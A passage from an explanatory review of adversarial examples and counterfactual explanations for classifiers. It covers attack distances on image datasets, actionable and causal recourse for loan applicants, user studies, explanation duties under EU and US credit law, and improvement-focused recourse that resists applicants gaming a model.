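For typical errors γ between 0.000001 and 0.0001, πγ is at most about 0.0003, which is much smaller than λ. The expression is then a very large negative number, so the bound guarantees nothing, because a probability is never negative. The targeted bound contains the same U_i and fails in the same way. For either bound to be informative on VegSeed, γ would have to exceed 0.25 even at the smallest size, and an error of 0.25 is already enough to turn any image into a plain grey square.

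The box calculation needs more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals. For images of 96 × 96 pixels, that is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions, and with so few images the calculated box tends to be too thin. But the bound would be informative only if λ were more than a thousand times too large.

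Image classes may still be vulnerable. According to *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a very small volume. Image classes seem to meet that condition, but it is not sufficient, because the classes must also lie far enough apart. In practice, attacks became easier as resolution increased. The error at which untargeted attacks reached 90% success fell about sixfold on Food-30 and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found, from samples of real datasets, that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much geometry, the data and the design of neural networks each contribute.

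### A third class in the way

An attack aimed at a specific class must move the input farther when another class lies between that class and the original. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, provide indirect evidence of how often this happens. To recover the original label of an adversarial example, they attack the example again until its class changes and take the new class as their guess.

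The guess is right when the region just across the boundary belongs to the original class. On the line with classes A, B and C, the nearest point of C borders B, so a second attack would return B although the original was A. Morimoto and colleagues aimed the first attack at the classes ranked second to fifth on the unaltered image. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the change for Carlini and Wagner's attack, then the share of original labels recovered by a second attack with a simple gradient method.

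| Images | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.42 (99%) | 1.65 (98%) | 1.81 (96%) | 1.99 (95%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.161 (100%) | 0.211 (95%) | 0.242 (92%) | 0.268 (88%) |
| ImageNet | 0.160 (97%) | 0.186 (89%) | 0.190 (85%) | 0.201 (83%) |

The untargeted version of the attack needed changes of 1.40, 0.157 and 0.154 on the three datasets, only 1 to 4% smaller than those needed to reach the runner-up class (rank 2). The changes needed to reach the rank 5 class were between a quarter and two thirds larger than for rank 2. Even at rank 5, the second attack usually led straight back to the original class, so a third class is probably in the way only in a minority of cases. These results fit *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), which measures how far an image is from the boundary in many perpendicular directions at once. The distance grows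 less than in proportion to the number of directions, so an image has many short ways out of its region.

Morimoto and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. In some cases, a third region separates the desired region from the original one. In others, the two regions are adjacent, but the second attack moves in the wrong direction. They illustrate each reason with a CIFAR-10 image on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which keeps similar items together but distorts distances. The maps make both explanations plausible but don't show what share of the failures each one explains.

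A crude search can add far more distance than targeting a third class does. On CIFAR-10, FGSM, which takes a single step in one fixed direction, needed a change of 1.06 to reach the runner-up and 9.18 to reach rank 5. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.268 for rank 5. After FGSM's step to rank 5, a second attack recovered the original label in only 12% of cases.

### Distances in tables of people

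For explanations of tabular data, the nearest equivalent comes from Sanderson and colleagues, whose GradCFA method targets "normal weight" for everyone in the obesity data. They grouped the results by original class and measured distance as the average change per feature, dividing each feature by its median absolute deviation. The distance was 0.21 from the underweight and lower overweight classes, which are both next to normal weight, 0.22 from the upper overweight class, and 0.26, 0.29 and 0.35 from the three levels of obesity. On the fetal health data, the distance to "normal" was 0.34 from "suspect" and 0.36 from "pathological", a difference too small to mean much without a measure of spread.

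The obesity data show the pattern expected of classes along a single scale. However, the figures are not minimum distances, because GradCFA also rewards counterfactuals that change few features, resemble real cases and differ from one another. When Sanderson and colleagues switched those rewards off, the distance on the obesity data dropped from 0.21 to 0.06. In one of their examples, a person 1.75 m tall weighs 100 kg, and the five counterfactuals weigh between 52 and 62 kg. At that height, a body mass index of 25, the usual upper limit for normal weight, corresponds to about 77 kg.

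These results can't be put on the same scale as the image results, because a mean squared error over pixels and an average change in median absolute deviations have different units. A ratio of distances would avoid this problem, but it requires an untargeted baseline, which Sanderson and colleagues did not compute. For the most obese group, the nearest other class is presumably the next level down, but the experiment does not show how near it is. The image figures also describe changes that fool the classifier on 90% of images, using attacks that try to minimize the change, whereas the tabular figures are averages over deliberately varied suggestions.

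The obesity data also have far fewer dimensions. For 30 equal regions in a cube with 480,000 dimensions, the theorem's extra distance ε₀ is 0.15% of the diagonal. For seven equal regions and the 16 features of the obesity data, scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is about 20%. Even if its assumptions held, the theorem would give no reason to expect "normal weight" to be almost as near as the next class down for a person in the highest obesity class.

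## How do loan explanations keep to changes an applicant can make?

The nearest point of a desired class is little use to an applicant who cannot get there. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions instead of points. An action a lists the change to each feature, and the problem becomes

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = t and a ∈ A(x),

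where A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. The set can differ from one person to the next. A cost replaces the distance because two changes of the same size can take very different amounts of effort.

The bank that scores people by income minus debt rejected an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, in units of €10,000. Suppose this applicant can raise their income by at most €10,000, and can pay off debt but not borrow more. Their highest possible score is then 4, with an income of 4 and no debt. Standard terms start at 2, so the applicant can reach them, and the smallest change that does so under ℓ2 is still the one to (3.5, 1.5). Premium terms start at 5, so the applicant cannot get them. A search that ignored A(x) would still recommend the nearest premium point, (5, 0), which requires €10,000 more income than the applicant can earn.

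### Kinds of limit

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, list the kinds of limit that a lender can usually read off the description of its own data:

| Kind of limit | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | Number of dependants | The change is 0 |
| One direction only | Holding a PhD, which people can gain but not lose | The change is 0 or more |
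| Bounds and whole numbers | Number of accounts | The new value is a whole number from 0 to 10 |
| Coded categories | "Married" and "single" as two yes-or-no features | Exactly one of them is 1 |
| Logical links | Employment and weekly working hours | Without a job, the hours are 0 |
| Knock-on changes | Years of account history and age | Age rises at least as much as the history |

Limits on a single feature are easy to enforce, because the search only has to narrow that feature's range. Links between features are harder to enforce. An applicant who waits three years to build a longer account history also becomes three years older, and a bank that gives lower scores to older applicants may refuse this one again.

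The result also depends heavily on the bounds. Ustun and colleagues point out that if no feature has a bound, a linear classifier with at least one changeable feature offers everybody recourse, because a large enough income can outweigh anything else. In the loan example, letting income rise by €20,000 instead of €10,000 makes premium terms reachable again, though only at the single point (5, 0). Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose bounds so that nobody wrongly concludes that an applicant has no options. The cost function then assigns very high values to absurd demands, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

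### The integer program

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem for linear classifiers with two classes, which give a person the desired outcome if a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, is at least zero. For approval at the example bank, the sum is income − debt − 2, which is −1 for this applicant. The method turns the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables that standard software can solve exactly.

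1. List the changes open to each feature. In steps of €5,000, income can change by 0, +0.5 or +1, and debt by 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 or −2. Fixed features drop out.
2. Give the k-th change to feature j a cost c_jk, worked out in advance.
3. Give each change a switch v_jk, which is 1 if the applicant makes that change and 0 otherwise. Give each feature a switch u_j, which is 1 if the feature stays the same. The condition u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1 then forces exactly one choice per feature.
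4. Translate the switches into an action: a_j = Σ_k a_jk·v_jk, where a_jk is the size of the k-th change.
5. Require the action to change the decision: Σ_j w_j·a_j must be at least minus the current sum. Here, the rise in income plus the fall in debt must be at least 1.
6. Among all the settings that meet these conditions, find the one with the lowest total cost Σ c_jk·v_jk.

Suppose the costs are percentiles, meaning the share of the bank's applicants that a change would take this applicant past:

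| Change | €5,000 | €10,000 | €15,000 | €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 10 | 18 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Lower debt | 6 | 15 | 27 | 45 |

Each of these three actions is just enough for approval: paying off €10,000 of debt has a cost of 15, changing both features by €5,000 has a cost of 16, and earning €10,000 more has a cost of 18. The program picks the debt repayment, although changing both features was the nearest option under ℓ2. Ustun and colleagues' own cost measure for audits is the largest percentile shift in any one feature. By that measure, changing both features has the lowest cost, 10.

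For advice to individuals, they propose a logarithmic cost that makes progress harder for people who are already near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. (They print the fraction in this formula upside down, which would make both costs negative.)

For premium terms, the rise in income plus the fall in debt would have to be at least 4, and the limits allow only 3. The solver reports that the program has no solution, and this is a proof because it has ruled out every combination on the list. An ordinary search that finds nothing may have missed the answer. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best action or prove that there was none.

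When a linear classifier's classes don't lie along a single scale, step 5 needs one inequality for each rival of the desired class.

To give applicants a choice, Ustun and colleagues solve the program repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features they just found. They call the resulting list a flipset. For the example applicant, the flipset would offer the debt repayment first, then the mixed action, then the higher income. A flipset can still mislead, because someone who pays off €10,000 but also changes a feature that isn't on the list may be refused again.

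The same program can audit a whole classifier. Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a model on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, with increasingly strong pressure to use few features. Test error hardly changed, but the strongest pressure left some customers without recourse and raised the median size of the change the others needed from 20 percentiles to 39. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Customers can't undo a past default, but a lender can replace this feature with one for recent defaults.

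A second audit removed people under 35 from the training data for another model. The median young adult needed a shift of 66 percentiles under that model, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

### When no allowed action works

Kothari and colleagues extend such proofs to any classifier that an auditor can query, as long as the features take a limited number of values. They list every point a person can reach through allowed actions, which they call the reachable set, and run the classifier on each point. If no point gets the desired class, the person has no recourse.

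With steps of €5,000, the example applicant can reach 15 points, counting the starting point. Three of these points still lead to rejection, twelve lead to standard terms and none leads to premium terms. The list of reachable points depends on neither the classifier nor the desired class, so a lender can reuse it for every class and every new model. Kothari and colleagues treat only two classes. For a bank with three, whether an applicant has recourse depends on the class they want.

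Even the most accurate classifier can leave people without recourse. Kothari and colleagues invent a dataset with two features, whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 people with a yes for both, 27 would fail to repay and 15 would repay, so the most accurate classifier refuses all 42, and none of them can change either feature to reverse the decision.

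A lender can sometimes rule this out without checking every point. If a classifier refuses everyone in a person's reachable set, it wrongly refuses all the good payers there. So if the classifier wrongly refuses a smaller share of all good payers than the reachable set contains, the person must have recourse. The invented dataset has 90 good payers, and 15 of them are among the 42. Any classifier that wrongly refused fewer than 15 good payers would have to approve the group, but the most accurate one wrongly refuses exactly 15.

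Kothari and colleagues then measured how often this happens with three types of model and three lending datasets. The table gives the share of refused people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

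These figures cover only limits that apply to everybody, such as physical limits and rules about protected characteristics. Personal circumstances can only add to these limits, so Kothari and colleagues recommend using such audits to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones. The lender's choice of model also affects recourse. XGBoost and random forest predicted repayment about equally well on the home equity data, so a lender could have cut the share without recourse by nine percentage points by choosing XGBoost.

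Common tools can misjudge whether an applicant has a change they can make. Among people whom XGBoost refused on the home equity data, DiCE gave 42.1% an action that broke at least one limit and gave 42.7% no action, though about half of the second group did have recourse. A proof that recourse exists can also be wrong if it leaves out some limits. Ustun and colleagues' tool enforces limits on single features but not links between them. When it used only the one-direction and whole-number limits, about 99% of the people whom logistic regression refused seemed to have recourse, but the full set of limits showed that 22.2% had none.

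### Plausible points and causal effects

An allowed action can lead to a combination of features that no real applicant has. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) therefore separates actionability from plausibility: users ensure actionability by naming the features they are willing to change, and a counterfactual is plausible if its values lie within the data distribution. A higher credit score can be plausible without being actionable. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) note in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the records may well contain someone similar to the applicant with a higher score, but nobody can act on a credit score directly.

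In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) also ask whether the route to the counterfactual is realistic. Their method builds a network of past cases by linking any two that are close together. Each link's length is the distance between the two cases multiplied by a weight that grows as the data around the link get sparser. The method removes links that break a limit, such as links between people of different sex, or links that would require a divorce when the applicant refuses one. An algorithm then finds the shortest route from the applicant to a case in the desired class that lies in a dense region and that the classifier is confident about. The method can therefore choose a more distant case over a nearby one if reaching the nearby one means crossing a gap in the data.

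According to *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), this approach relies on the hypothesis that a counterfactual is actionable if a path of training cases leads to it. That hypothesis seems weak for credit records. A path shows that people exist at every step, but not that anybody has moved from one step to the next. A path through slightly older and slightly richer customers may take 20 years to follow, even if there are many customers at every step. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on artificial points and handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of intermediate zeros.

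Karimi and colleagues criticise reading actions straight off a counterfactual. In their example, a person earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and gets a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for the loan because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. An explanation should therefore look for the intervention that takes the least effort, taking into account its effects on other features. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance.

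Each requirement changes the answer for the bank's applicant, who has €30,000 of income and €20,000 of debt and wants standard terms. Suppose only three past applicants had similar finances: one with €35,000 of income and €20,000 of debt, one with €40,000 and €20,000, and one with €32,000 and €12,000.

| Requirement | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point with standard terms | €35,000 | €15,000 |
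| Actionable, for someone whose income cannot rise | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Plausible, meaning it must match a past applicant | €32,000 | €12,000 |
| Reachable through past applicants, in ℓ2 steps of at most €6,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Causal, for someone who acts only on income and puts a quarter of any raise towards debt | €38,000 | €18,000 |

The requirements can also conflict. An applicant whose income cannot rise has to cut their debt to €10,000, but no past applicant has that combination of income and debt, so a search confined to past applicants finds nothing. Kothari and colleagues name this kind of search as one reason why tools miss recourse that exists.

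Causal effects can also work against an applicant. If a better-paid job requires a car, and every extra €10,000 of income brings €3,000 of new debt, then the applicant who earns €10,000 more scores only 1.7 and is refused again. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the changed features don't affect other features.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. The model considered one 32-year-old man a bad risk. The ordinary counterfactual would have had him wait six years, while the causal method would have let him wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 such people, following the ordinary advice took 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These results depend on a causal diagram that Karimi and colleagues supplied themselves and equations they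 fitted to the data. A lender with the wrong diagram would give wrong advice just as confidently. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) takes hard limits from experts and infers softer causal ones from the data.

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that no method can maximise all the desirable properties at once. Most methods therefore add them up with weights or rank them by priority, and few researchers justify their choice. Laugel and colleagues suggest showing people several counterfactuals instead of one. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, likewise finds no single best method, and recommends running several methods and discarding every result that another beats on every measure.

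### Hidden assumptions

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientists Solon Barocas and Manish Raghavan object to the whole approach in their 2020 paper *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. In fact, an applicant who takes a better-paid job raises their income and also resets their length of employment to zero, which may count against them.
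- The training data alone show how to compare one feature with another. Percentile costs rely on this, although moving up ten percentiles in income and ten in debt may take very different amounts of effort.
- Features matter only for the decision at hand. A second job may win the loan and cost the applicant the time they need to look after a child.
- The model stays the same, never penalises an improvement, and has only two outcomes. If the bank raises its threshold from 2 to 2.5 while the applicant is saving, the point (3.5, 1.5) no longer brings approval. The three-class bank breaks the assumption about two outcomes from the start.

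Barocas and colleagues also see a paradox. Lenders offer these explanations out of respect for the applicant's autonomy, but to give good advice a lender would have to know a great deal about the applicant's life.

The objection is strong against any A(x) that a lender writes for all applicants. It is weaker against Kothari and colleagues' audits, which use only undisputed limits and so can still prove that a model leaves someone with no way to be approved. But the audits don't show which of the remaining options are realistic for a particular applicant. Applicants could instead enter their own limits, an approach with some support from experiments with people.

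### Which explanations people prefer and learn from

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 online workers to imagine 20 loan refusals and choose between two ways of getting approval. One option was nearer to the original application, and the other was easier according to weights the researchers had set. Participants preferred the nearer option in about 64% of cases. One participant said they would rather move from a private employer to the government than reduce the amount they were asking for. The 64% doesn't show how often people prefer the nearest option in general, because the researchers used only pairs in which the nearer option was not the easier one.

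In a second study, 41 people took part in two interviews. Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found it to change each of five features. In the second interview, participants chose between the nearest option and the one that was easiest for them by those estimates, and they chose the personalized option 80.2% of the time. Many also had firm limits. One would not consider an income rise above 20%, because it would mean changing jobs, and another ruled out a credit score above 780. Whether the suggested figures were round numbers made no difference.

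Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings into a model in which people first reject any option that exceeds one of their limits, then pick the least demanding of the rest by their own weights. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but those choices came from the same interviews they had used to build it. The participants, recruited largely through a university and personal contacts, never had to carry out what they chose. Still, the results fit Barocas and colleagues' criticism of comparing features using only the data.

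Plausible counterfactuals did worse in one test than their supporters would expect. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people feed a pack of imaginary aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree determined how fast the pack grew. After every second round, the game showed each player a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the better choice closest to their own, and the other saw a plausible one, meaning one that appeared in the tree's training data.

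Among the 74 of 100 players who passed the checks for careless play, the group that saw the closest choices did better over 12 rounds than the group that saw the plausible ones. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite. The difference became statistically significant only in the last two rounds. The two groups rated the explanations about equally useful and were equally good at naming the plants that mattered.

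Kuhl and colleagues suggest that newcomers to the game's invented world don't know what is typical there, so a realistic example has no advantage for them, whereas a close one is easier to compare with what they just did. Loan applicants do know roughly what people earn and owe, and every change takes them effort or money, so the game is weak evidence of which explanation would serve them best. It does show that plausible explanations aren't necessarily clearer. Evidence on this is generally thin. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of papers on explainable AI said that explanations serve users, although most included no user study.

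### What lenders must tell applicants

European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of an automated credit decision, but not to a list of actions that would reverse it. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on the General Data Protection Regulation in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). People can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (paragraph 66, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court suggested that telling people how far different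 data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over the algorithm would not be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

A counterfactual explanation could therefore satisfy the judgment without being actionable. Limiting it to actionable changes could even defeat the purpose. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's gender can support a discrimination complaint, but a search that treats gender as fixed will never return it.

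Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations in certain circumstances. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that applicants who receive a counterfactual will try to infer what they should do in real life, and that these inferences may be wrong when the model is complex.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. According to the regulator's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022), a lender must state the principal reasons its system actually used, even if their link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. It may not write only that the applicant's score was too low, but it "need not describe how or why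 a factor adversely affected an applicant". The example bank could write "excessive obligations in relation to income" and leave out the amounts. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a flipset to these notices, but the rules don't require one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the statute and the regulation stayed in place. In April 2026 the bureau narrowed other parts of Regulation B. The changes that NCLC criticises in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* concern fair-lending enforcement, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the notices that follow a refusal. In May 2026 the bureau issued a new circular with much the same message as the old one,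 that lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons when they use a complex or proprietary model, as Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

The American duty to explain also depends on which outcome the applicant asked for. Under Regulation B, refusing the requested terms normally counts as adverse action, unless the lender offers other terms and the applicant accepts them. If the example applicant applies for premium terms and accepts standard ones, Regulation B does not require the bank to explain why it refused the desired class.

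## Does reaching the approved class mean the applicant deserves the loan?

A bank approves a loan when it predicts that the applicant will repay. A search for the nearest approved point doesn't check whether the applicant will actually do so. Freiesleben describes an applicant who could get approved in two ways. She could earn €5,000 more a year and have one fewer outstanding loan, or, because this bank also counts pets, she could claim to have two more than she does. The lie is fairly safe because there is often no official record of who owns a fish or a bird.

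Both changes turn the refusal into an approval, but the second form is an adversarial example only if the applicant would not repay the loan. If she would have repaid it, the refusal was a mistake and her lie leads to the correct decision. The form is then dishonest, but it doesn't meet Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example.

### Changing the form and changing the facts

Freiesleben distinguishes two levels at which a change can work. A change to the input works at the model level if it changes the classifier's output, and a change in the applicant's circumstances works at the real-world level if it changes the outcome the classifier is supposed to predict, which here is repayment. Falsely claiming to own pets works only at the model level, and so does buying two goldfish and reporting them truthfully.

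The higher salary probably helps at both levels, but success at one still doesn't guarantee success at the other, because by the time the applicant earns it, she may be older or the bank may use a different algorithm. According to Freiesleben, the two levels coincide only in artificial settings where the model matches the real process perfectly and the changes actually improve the outcome.

An approval also means little where the bank has no comparable cases. According to Freiesleben, Thibault Laugel and colleagues warned in 2019 that searches using common distances such as ℓ1 can return "unjustified" counterfactuals, which come from outside the training data. Suppose no past applicant had both a salary below €15,000 and six pets. The classifier still assigns that combination a class, and if the class is "approved", a search may recommend it even though no repayment record supports it.

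### Advice that raises the chance of repayment

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes "acceptance", a change in the classifier's decision, from "improvement", a change in the underlying fact. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a classifier rates them unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops hide a symptom and get the visitor in, but they don't make the visitor any less likely to be infected, whereas a vaccination does.

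Ordinary recourse looks for the cheapest action that leads to acceptance. Improvement-focused recourse changes the condition:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ.

Y = 1 means the applicant repays, x lists her features before she acts, do(a) means she actually carries out the action a, and γ is a chosen target. The condition does not include the classifier.

Suppose a bank's classifier gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying, and the bank approves anyone with at least 50%. The classifier adds one percentage point for each extra €1,000 of salary, five for paying off her only loan, and five for each extra pet. The salary and loan changes raise her true chance of repaying by the same amounts, but pets don't affect it. Each extra €1,000 of salary takes her one unit of effort, paying off the loan takes three, and falsely reporting an extra pet takes half a unit.

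| Action | Effort | Classifier's estimate | True chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Claim two more pets | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Pay off the loan and earn €5,000 more | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Pay off the loan and earn €15,000 more | 18 | 60% | 60% |

A search for the easiest way to get accepted recommends the pets option. If the bank rules that out, the search recommends the third row, which leaves the applicant with a 50% chance of repaying. Improvement-focused recourse with a target of 60% recommends the last row, which takes more than twice the effort.

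A classifier could still reject someone who has improved, but König and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If the classifier's scores equal the true chances on average among people who took the action, and the bank approves scores above a threshold τ, the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − τ)/(1 − τ), where γ is the probability of improvement. For γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 90%. If the bank accepted only 80% of these people, the whole group's average score could be at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is less than 0.95.

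They tested the method on four simulated datasets. In one, a classifier predicts programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactuals and the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as more commits (saved changes to code), and almost nobody who followed them became skilled. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience. When every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse led to improvement for only about half the people, because it stopped at the 50% threshold.

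Other classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data also accepted nearly as many of the applicants who had followed the improvement-focused advice as the original model did, while they often refused those who had followed the ordinary advice. But all of these tests assumed correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have.

### When many applicants follow the advice

Advice that is good for one applicant can raise a bank's error rate when many follow it. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, of whom 20 would have repaid, so it makes 20 mistakes. All 100 then do just enough to reach the edge of the approved region, where the chance of repayment is 50%. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, distinguish two extremes. In the "compliant" case, people's chances of repaying change along with their features, so 50 of the 100 default and the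 bank makes 50 mistakes. In the "defiant" case, only the features change, so 80 default and the bank makes 80 mistakes.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier rises in both cases if the advice takes people only as far as the boundary and the two classes are equally likely there. In a simulated example with two overlapping groups, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% in the compliant case and 50% in the defiant one. Many newer methods move people further into the approved region, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that these methods check how common a combination of features is, not how often people with that combination repay.

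They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial. This is convincing for the defiant case. In the compliant case, the conclusion depends on treating a missed good borrower and a default as equally bad and ignoring everything else. In the example above, 30 more people became able to repay, and 50 people got loans and repaid them. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would also set a higher threshold, and at 80% only 20 of the 100 compliant applicants would default. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that separate losses for lenders and users might lead to different conclusions.

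Fokkema and colleagues' experiments on real data mostly agree with their theorem. On census records, following Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30%. The error rate of gradient-boosted trees fell from 15% to 5%, which Fokkema and colleagues think may happen when a classifier does little better than guessing among the people it refuses. Nobody can observe whether people would have achieved the outcome after changing their features, so the experiments drew the outcomes from a second model, under the compliant assumption.

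A bank that expects people to follow its advice can move its threshold in advance. If everybody within a certain distance of the threshold will cross it, the bank can move it by that distance, and the same people get loans as before. In the defiant case, the applicants' effort then achieves nothing. In the compliant case, the bank makes fewer mistakes, but some borrowers have had to reduce their risk of default to get a loan they would have got under the old threshold anyway.

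A bank that does not plan ahead will run into the same effects when it retrains. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice performatively valid if the people who would be accepted by the old classifier after following it would also be accepted by the best classifier retrained on data that include people who followed the advice. For example, a company might tell rejected applicants for programming jobs to be more active on GitHub. Activity is an effect of skill, but some tools can fake it. If many applicants use these tools, activity stops predicting skill, and the retrained classifier may ignore it and reject them again.

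König and colleagues prove that, without unmeasured common causes, advice can become invalid in only two ways. Either the advice is to change an effect of the outcome, or the classifier or the advice depended on such an effect. The second way is less obvious because it can invalidate even advice to get a degree. In their example, half the applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active. The company therefore refuses only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and tells them to get a degree.

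Getting a degree makes only 18% of refused applicants qualified, because they are the people with the least autonomy, a trait the company doesn't measure. Suppose the company retrains its classifier on 100 records, 80 from the original population and 20 from refused applicants who then got a degree. The 80 include 40 degree holders, of whom 22 are qualified, and about 4 of the 20 are qualified. In total, 26 of the 60 degree holders are qualified, or 43%, so the new classifier refuses everybody with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

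Advice to change only causes stays valid if the unmeasured influences are drawn afresh before the second application, as the weather might be. It also stays valid if those influences do not change and the features are as informative about them afterwards as before, which holds in linear models with additive noise. In experiments on five kinds of simulated data and one real dataset of college grades, the improvement-focused method's acceptance rates did not change after retraining. On the college data, the rates for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. König and colleagues made effects easier to change than causes in these experiments, so the results show how badly advice can fail when gaming the model is easier than improving, but they don't measure how often that happens.

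### Does the bank owe the applicant its actual rule?

Improvement-focused advice to the applicant in the table would be to pay off her loan and earn more. It would leave out that the bank counts pets, which she needs to know if she wants to contest the refusal.

König and colleagues (2022) accept this point. Contesting a decision means asking whether it is correct by common sense or by moral or legal standards, so the explanation has to reflect how the model reached it. They imagine someone refused entry to an event because a classifier has linked the person's country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would hide the problem, so they suggest also explaining that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk.

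Another objection is that the bank refuses some applicants by mistake. Of 100 applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, about 40 would have repaid without changing anything. Telling them to earn €15,000 more puts the burden of the bank's error on them. A lender that chooses the advice also decides what counts as an improvement, and König and colleagues (2025) warn that lenders could use recourse to steer applicants towards institutional goals that conflict with the applicants' own.

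The main argument against full disclosure is that it also shows people how to cheat. A bank that promises to approve anyone with two more pets would have to approve some people who won't repay, and if it makes no promise, an applicant may buy the pets and still be rejected. This is a good argument against presenting the rule as advice, but a poor one for hiding it from someone who wants to challenge it. If revealing that it counts pets would let applicants cheat, the bank could stop counting them, though its predictions may become less accurate because features that are easy to fake can predict well.

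### Forged applications

A fraudster wants acceptance without improvement. Attacks on images try to make changes that people can't see, but this idea doesn't carry over directly to a form, where every field is in plain view. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, proposed measuring how noticeable a change is by how likely an expert is to check the field. Their algorithm, LowProFool, minimises

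L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖.

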